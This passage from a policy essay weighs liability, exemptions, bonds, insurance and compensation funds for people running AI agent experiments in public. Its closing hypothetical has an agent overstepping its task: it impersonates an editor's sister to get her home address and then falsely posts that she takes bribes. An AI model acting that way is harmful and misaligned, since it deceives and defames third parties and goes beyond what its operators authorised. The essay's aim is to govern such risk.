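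Published estimates of the danger of gain-of-function research differ wildly. Selgelid's *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) cites one estimate of between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths for each year that one laboratory operates, and another of one pandemic in 33 billion years. The experts who made these estimates had decades of laboratory records, but experimenters with agents have almost nothing comparable. The rates from AISI's July tests apply only to hacking tasks with the safety filters off.

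The learning value is even harder to estimate. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) points out that a laboratory accident follows a known series of steps, and an analyst can put a rough probability on each. Nobody can list the possible results of research in the same way. Consultants who studied the flu experiments for the US government put numbers on many of the risks but described the benefits only in words.

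Farquhar and colleagues would therefore put a price only on the risk, add that price to the project's budget, and let the funder decide whether the science is worth the full cost. In the example, the risk would add $102,000 to the ordinary costs. The funder could ask for a different experiment without knowing exactly what the finding was worth.

An experiment can be unfair even when its total benefits exceed its total harms. Adding up gains and losses ignores who bears them, so a project could pass this test if it ruined one shopkeeper but slightly improved a thousand companies' software. The shopkeeper would have a good objection unless somebody compensated them.

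### How an exemption affects care

Economists have a standard model of how liability affects care, which Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, sets out. In a slightly extended version, an operator chooses the level of care *x* that minimises

*c(x) + s · p(x) · h*

Here *c(x)* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the chance of harm, which falls as care increases, and *h* is the size of the harm. *s* is the share of the harm that the operator pays for. In Shavell's basic version, the operator pays for all of it, so *s* is 1. The operator's costs are then the same as society's, and the operator keeps adding precautions until another dollar of care would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

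The table gives invented figures for an experiment that might do $20,000 of harm. The last three columns show the operator's total expected cost.

| Precautions | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Operator pays all the harm (*s* = 1) | Operator pays half (*s* = 0.5) | Exempt operator (*s* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20% | $4,000 | $2,000 | **$0** |
| List of permitted contacts | $500 | 8% | $2,100 | **$1,300** | $500 |
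| List and live monitoring | $1,500 | 2% | **$1,900** | $1,700 | $1,500 |
| List, monitoring and approval of every message | $4,000 | 1% | $4,200 | $4,100 | $4,000 |

An operator who pays for all the harm chooses the list and live monitoring, which also costs society the least. One who pays half chooses only the list, and an exempt operator takes no precautions. With these figures, the operator would give up monitoring if their share fell below about 83%, so even a partial exemption can have a large effect.

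Real operators also care about their consciences, their reputations and their accounts with developers. AISI tightened its controls after July even though nobody had sued it. An exemption might therefore make little difference to a public institute or a well-known university laboratory, but it would matter more for people nobody is watching.

However, many of those people already pay for very little of the harm they do. If outsiders identify and sue only one operator in ten, the expected share is 0.1, and the operator in the table takes no precautions even without an exemption. Shavell proposes multiplying the damages, so that an operator with a one in ten chance of being caught pays ten times the harm. That works badly for an artist who couldn't pay even the original damages. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2011) finds that the state should use liability as fully as it can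 and add a tax only to make up for harm that nobody would sue over. A registration fee for public experiments could serve as that tax, especially if it rose with the number of strangers the agent might contact.

Operators decide how many experiments to run, as well as how much care to take. Under a negligence rule, an operator who takes reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that still occurs. If a court regarded the list and monitoring as reasonable, the operator would pay $1,500 for precautions and leave outsiders with the remaining $400 of expected harm. An experiment worth $1,600 to the operator would then go ahead, even though it costs $1,900 in total. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, argues that this happens even when courts apply the rule perfectly, and that strict liability is better at controlling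 the amount of risky activity. This matters especially for agents, because an operator can repeat a run a thousand times with hardly any effort.

### The reply that knowledge benefits everyone

Experimenters can reply that their findings help people who never pay for them. If a red-teamer discovers that a popular model cheats pensioners, pensioners benefit, but the red-teamer may get only a small bounty or nothing. Making the finder bear the whole cost would lead to too little research.

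Hylton (2008), in *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability*, argues that the choice between strict liability and negligence depends on whether people impose similar risks on each other, and on how much of an activity's risks and benefits fall on others. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but outsiders such as shopkeepers and artists don't release agents into other people's inboxes. This one-sided risk counts in favour of strict liability, while widely shared findings count in favour of a milder rule.

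Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give the best formal case for a safe harbour. In their model, a firm receives only part of the benefit its work brings to society. Some firms are unsafe unless they take precautions, and others are safe without them. Courts sometimes mistake a safe firm for an unsafe one and make it pay damages, and the fear of this keeps some useful firms from starting. A regulator can help by inspecting firms beforehand and protecting those it judges safe. The protection should be complete if the benefits to society are large enough; otherwise, a firm that passed inspection should still pay damages, but less. They suggest that complete protection might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes.

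The figures in the table illustrate the argument. An academic's study would be worth $10,000 to society but only $1,700 to the academic. Under full liability, the study costs the academic $1,900 in precautions and expected damages, so the academic drops it and society gains nothing. With an exemption, the academic goes ahead without precautions. Society then gains $10,000 minus $4,000 of expected harm, or $6,000, so the exemption is better than losing the study.

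But a grant of $300 would do better than the exemption. The study would go ahead, and the academic would still use the list and monitoring because they would have to pay for any harm. Society would gain $8,100. Schwartzstein and Shleifer rule out this solution by assumption, arguing that taxes are costly to raise and that many firms would claim their work benefits everyone. Those are reasonable worries about subsidising whole industries, but governments, foundations and arts councils already give grants for research and art. In a model of polluting firms that also develop cleaner technology, Endres, Friehe and Rundshagen (2014) show that liability combined with a research subsidy can produce the right amounts of both pollution and innovation, at least when the policymaker has complete information. A funder of agent experiments won't have complete information, but even a rough grant leaves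 experimenters with a reason to take care, because they remain liable for harm.

The model's safe harbour is also poorly suited to risky agents. It protects firms that a regulator has found not to need precautions, whereas a red-teamer often chooses an agent because it may misbehave. When there is no liability at all, every firm in the model operates without taking precautions.

A moral version of the reply is that outsiders ought to accept small inconveniences for everyone's sake. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* makes this case for research on medical records. It starts from the philosopher Peter Singer's example of someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial by comparison. It argues that people similarly ought to contribute to research that helps others greatly at minimal risk to themselves.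 Researchers may then proceed without their consent, but should normally ask for it when the risk is greater.

Spending ten minutes answering an agent's email might count as an easy rescue, but enduring a false accusation of fraud would not. The article also observes that the benefits of such research spread widely while any harm falls on a few people, and suggests that everyone could pay for compensation through taxes. That seems right. If everyone benefits from the knowledge, everyone has a reason to share its cost, but that benefit gives the person harmed no reason to bear more than anyone else.

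### Ways to divide the cost

A legislature could lift criminal penalties for experimenters and leave outsiders' claims for compensation untouched. The operator would still have to pay for all the harm it caused, so it would still have reason to be careful. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), ARI's report on agents, describes a similar arrangement for developers. A developer that accepted outside audits would be immune from claims by customers who chose to use its agent but would remain liable to bystanders. Unlike bystanders, customers can negotiate a lower price or go elsewhere.

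Courts rarely award anything for lost time or annoyance, so operators may pay for little of the harm they cause, even without an exemption. To fix this, operators could agree to a price list in return for freedom from prosecution. They might pay, for example, $50 to anyone their agent deceives and $60 for each hour that somebody spends cleaning up after it. Haykel recommends such schedules for compensation funds, and they would work equally well for individual operators.

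#### Bonds and compulsory insurance

A right to compensation is worth little if the operator has no money. An operator with savings of $1,000 who might do $20,000 of harm can lose only a twentieth of that amount, so *s* is 0.05 and the operator has little financial reason to take precautions. One of Shavell's remedies is to require people to have a minimum amount of assets before they take part in a dangerous activity.

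A bond does this directly. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents post cryptocurrency as security for the damage they may do, but the operator could instead deposit ordinary money with a third party. A $20,000 bond would bring *s* back to 1 in the example, and the operator would get the money back after the claims period. If the operator could otherwise earn 5% a year, locking up the money for six months would cost about $500. A university could easily afford that. Many artists could not raise $20,000, though a gallery that believed in the work could post the bond for them.

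No bond of a reasonable size would cover a $5 million loss, but insurance could. Farquhar and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for the most dangerous biological research, because many universities insure themselves and could not pay for a catastrophe. Requiring insurance would also apply the test for going public. For the 200-run experiment with its rare large loss, an insurer that knew the odds would charge at least $102,000. The team would know that price before it started, even though the loss would probably never happen.

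Insurance can also make operators careless, since somebody else pays. Shavell shows that this need not happen if the insurer can observe the operator's care and set the premium accordingly. If it can't, it usually covers only part of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) lists other tools, such as monitoring customers, refusing to insure them unless they follow safety rules, and rejecting claims after gross negligence. These could work well for agents, which leave detailed logs. An insurer could refuse to pay for any run that lacked a complete log or a working stop control. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that insurance settles who pays but encourages carelessness unless liability still depends on whether someone checked the agent's limits.

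Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most when the risk is catastrophic and falls on people who aren't customers, and much less when losses are small. Insurance would therefore suit a company testing a powerful hacking model better than an artist whose agent writes odd letters. Trout works for a company that insures AI and would presumably benefit from a requirement to buy insurance. But the article is more credible because it also discusses insurers that underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged those customers to hide information.

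The insurance market may not be ready in any case. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), ordinary business policies currently cover most of the risk from agents but were never priced for it. In the surveys it cites, nearly half of the underwriters at the insurance market Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The article predicts that explicit cover will be achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) adds that most legal proposals take the expected losses as given, although a way to work them out from an agent's behaviour is still missing. Until insurers can estimate those losses, requiring every experimenter to buy cover could amount to a ban.

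*A python's embrace?* (Winters, 2026) studied a University of Oxford trial of two old malaria drugs as protection against Covid-19. Both drugs had strong safety records, but the trial had to buy extra local insurance policies for more than £110,000, and these delayed approval by up to nine months in some countries. When vaccines became available in early 2021, only two countries were recruiting participants. Insurance was one of several causes of the delay, but the case is a good argument against applying the same insurance rule to every agent experiment. Small experiments with strict limits could post a bond, and only those that could do very large harm would also need insurance.

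#### Compensation funds

With a no-fault fund, outsiders would only have to show that an agent harmed them in one of the listed ways, not that anyone was careless. This would greatly reduce legal costs, which Shavell puts at a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives in court. A fund could also pay people who can't find out who ran the agent, as motor insurers' schemes do for victims of hit-and-run drivers.

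But if every operator paid the same fee, the fund would give them no reason to take care. Haykel points to a better model, the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. A similar fund for agents would pay outsiders quickly and still bill careless operators later.

The size of the fund is a more difficult problem. If 300 registered experiments a year each had $400 of expected harm, a fund would need $120,000 a year plus running costs. One $5 million loss would use up more than 41 years of contributions. A voluntary fund would also tend to lose its safest members, because they would be subsidising everyone else.

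The state could make up the difference. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) questions whether public money should cover private technological risks that, unlike vaccination, don't clearly produce a public good. Few of the scholars Tran discusses support fully state-funded schemes, except where the state is involved, as in a regulatory sandbox. On that reasoning, taxpayers might fairly contribute when a public body approved an experiment and will use its results, but not when a hobbyist ran one out of curiosity.

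Universities could also set up their own funds. The University of Washington has had one for medical trials since 1979, according to Winters. It provides free treatment and caps payments for other costs at about $10,000, and participants who claim must give up their right to sue. People who volunteered for a trial may find these terms acceptable, but it would be hard to justify imposing them on an outsider.

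#### Caps on damages

A cap lets the operator know the most they could have to pay. Haykel considers it a possible compromise because some deterrence remains. In the table, a $5,000 cap would set *s* to 0.25, and the operator would keep the list of contacts but drop the monitoring.

Caps are least helpful when the harm is most severe. In 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered life-changing injuries in a drug trial at Northwick Park in London. The German company responsible had insured the trial for only £2 million in total. According to Winters, the men's lawyers said the company offered them interim payments of £5,000 each if they accepted arbitration. Outsiders hurt by an agent would be in a similar position whenever the harm exceeded the cap, but unlike the volunteers, they would not have agreed to take part.

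The nuclear industry has a partial solution. The Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 American law, capped nuclear plant operators' liability and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered. Farquhar and colleagues note that protecting operators from liability above the insured amount can encourage excessive risks, and that the current law requires the companies to contribute jointly to a further pool of more than $10 billion. Capping an experimenter's liability is much easier to defend if someone else has already agreed to pay the rest.

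### Conditions that could make an exemption safer

Any exemption from criminal penalties could come with conditions. The useful ones reduce the chance or size of harm, make the operator more likely to pay for it, or increase what other people learn.

Prior registration is the cheapest option. Before the first run, the operator would file the experiment's purpose and the agent's tools and limits with a public body. This would stop operators from falsely claiming after an accident that they had been running an experiment. The body could keep the plan secret until the experiment ends, so that the people the agent contacts aren't forewarned. Registration doesn't make a reckless plan safer, but it could produce figures that insurers lack. If operators also had to report how many runs they completed, including the uneventful ones, analysts could calculate how often agents do harm.

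Limits on spending and contacts reduce the harm itself, provided that software outside the agent enforces them. A spending limit is easy to set but prevents less harm than it seems to, because an agent can do great damage with a free email account. Limits on whom the agent can write to, and on whether it can publish text or upload code, are more important, but they also reduce what the experiment can teach. If an experiment run under sensible limits would teach nothing that a contained test couldn't, it is probably dangerous, and the operator should have to make a much stronger case for it.

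Live monitoring helps only if the person watching understands what the agent is doing and can stop it at once. It is also expensive. If each of the 200 runs in the earlier example lasted three hours and the monitor earned $30 an hour, monitoring would cost $18,000, which is more than the $15,000 the extra learning is worth. The public experiment would then not be worth doing even without the rare large loss. An operator who ignores the cost of precautions will run public experiments too often.

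A named operator is essential, because people can't claim compensation from someone they can't identify. Some artists work anonymously, and some red-teamers fear retaliation from the companies they criticise, so the registration body could keep operators' names private and release them only to someone with a plausible claim. Each agent's messages could carry a registration number that outsiders could look up. This would reveal that the sender was an agent, which would spoil some experiments, so in those cases the operator could send the number afterwards.

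Prompt notice lets people limit the damage by changing a password, cancelling an order or correcting a false story. But a notice is also an admission, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that penalising laboratories for reporting accidents makes research less safe in the long run. They suggest forbidding insurers from raising premiums after a report. An exemption could likewise keep protecting operators from prosecution if they told the affected people within a day, though they would still pay for the harm. Operators who hid the incident would lose that protection.

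Experimenters who say that their findings benefit everyone should have to publish them. They should include failed runs and any harm done, so that others don't repeat the experiment without knowing the risk. Publication may need to wait a few weeks while a developer fixes a dangerous flaw. Experimenters should remove outsiders' names, because a paper or exhibition that reprints an agent's accusation can harm the person accused a second time. An artist could meet the publication requirement with a short factual account alongside the work.

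Of these conditions, enforced limits and a named operator who can pay help outsiders most. Registration and publication mainly help future experimenters and regulators, so they would be poor substitutes if a legislature wanted to limit paperwork.

### Five kinds of protection and three operators

| Protection | Who is most likely to get it | What it can lift | Can outsiders still claim compensation? | Main weakness when the actor is an agent |
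|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security research exemption | People looking for flaws in a system | Prosecution or punishment for some hacking offences | Usually | The people the agent affects don't own the system under study |
| Company promise | Testers who follow the company's rules | The company's own claims, and sometimes account bans | Yes | The company can't give consent for strangers |
| Art or public-interest defence | Artists, journalists and academics who planned to publish | Some offences, or part of the punishment | Usually | Operators can't easily justify acts they knew nothing about |
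| Ethics approval | Academics | No legal liability | Yes | The agent can depart from the approved plan |
| Test permit | Companies with a defined product | A regulator's fines or named rules | Yes, though in Delaware's draft often only from the agent's company | The agent may have no fixed purpose |

In a hypothetical case, an artist, an academic and a red-teamer each run the same agent, whose goal is to get a letter about road safety into 50 local newspapers. After several rejections, the agent telephones one newspaper, pretends to be an editor's sister and obtains the editor's home address. It then posts online that the editor takes bribes. None of the operators asked for this or foresaw it, and each finds out from the log the next morning. All three are assumed to have the most generous version of each protection available anywhere.

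The security research exemptions cover none of them, because nobody was looking for flaws in the newspaper's computers. The red-teamer comes closest to qualifying because they set out to test how the model reacts to rejection, but the model and the newspaper belong to different companies.

A company promise gives the red-teamer more protection. If the developer had chosen the red-teamer as an independent evaluator under the EU code, it could hardly close the red-teamer's account over one false post. The academic might also qualify as an evaluator. An artist would more likely have to rely on a public statement like HackerOne's, and an agent that can post anything about real people probably doesn't meet the statement's conditions.

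The artist has a stronger position on the home address. Under British data protection law, the artist and the academic could both invoke the public-interest defence for people who intend to publish. A red-teamer who planned only a private report to the developer would have to prove that obtaining the address was actually justified. None of the three foresaw the deception, so in practice they need a defence only if they keep the address.

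Only the academic is likely to have gone to an ethics board. The board might have insisted that the agent only send letters, and then the editor would never have heard of the experiment. None of the three could get a permit, because they have no product to bring to market and getting letters into newspapers isn't a regulated use of AI.

The editor can sue any of them for defamation, and none of the five protections would stop her. How much she receives depends mainly on how much money the operator has. If a court awarded her $20,000, the academic's university could probably pay. The artist with savings of $1,000 could not, and the red-teamer might have done the work through a company with no money. If each operator had a $20,000 bond or an insurance policy in place before the first letter went out, she would receive the same amount whichever of them she sued.
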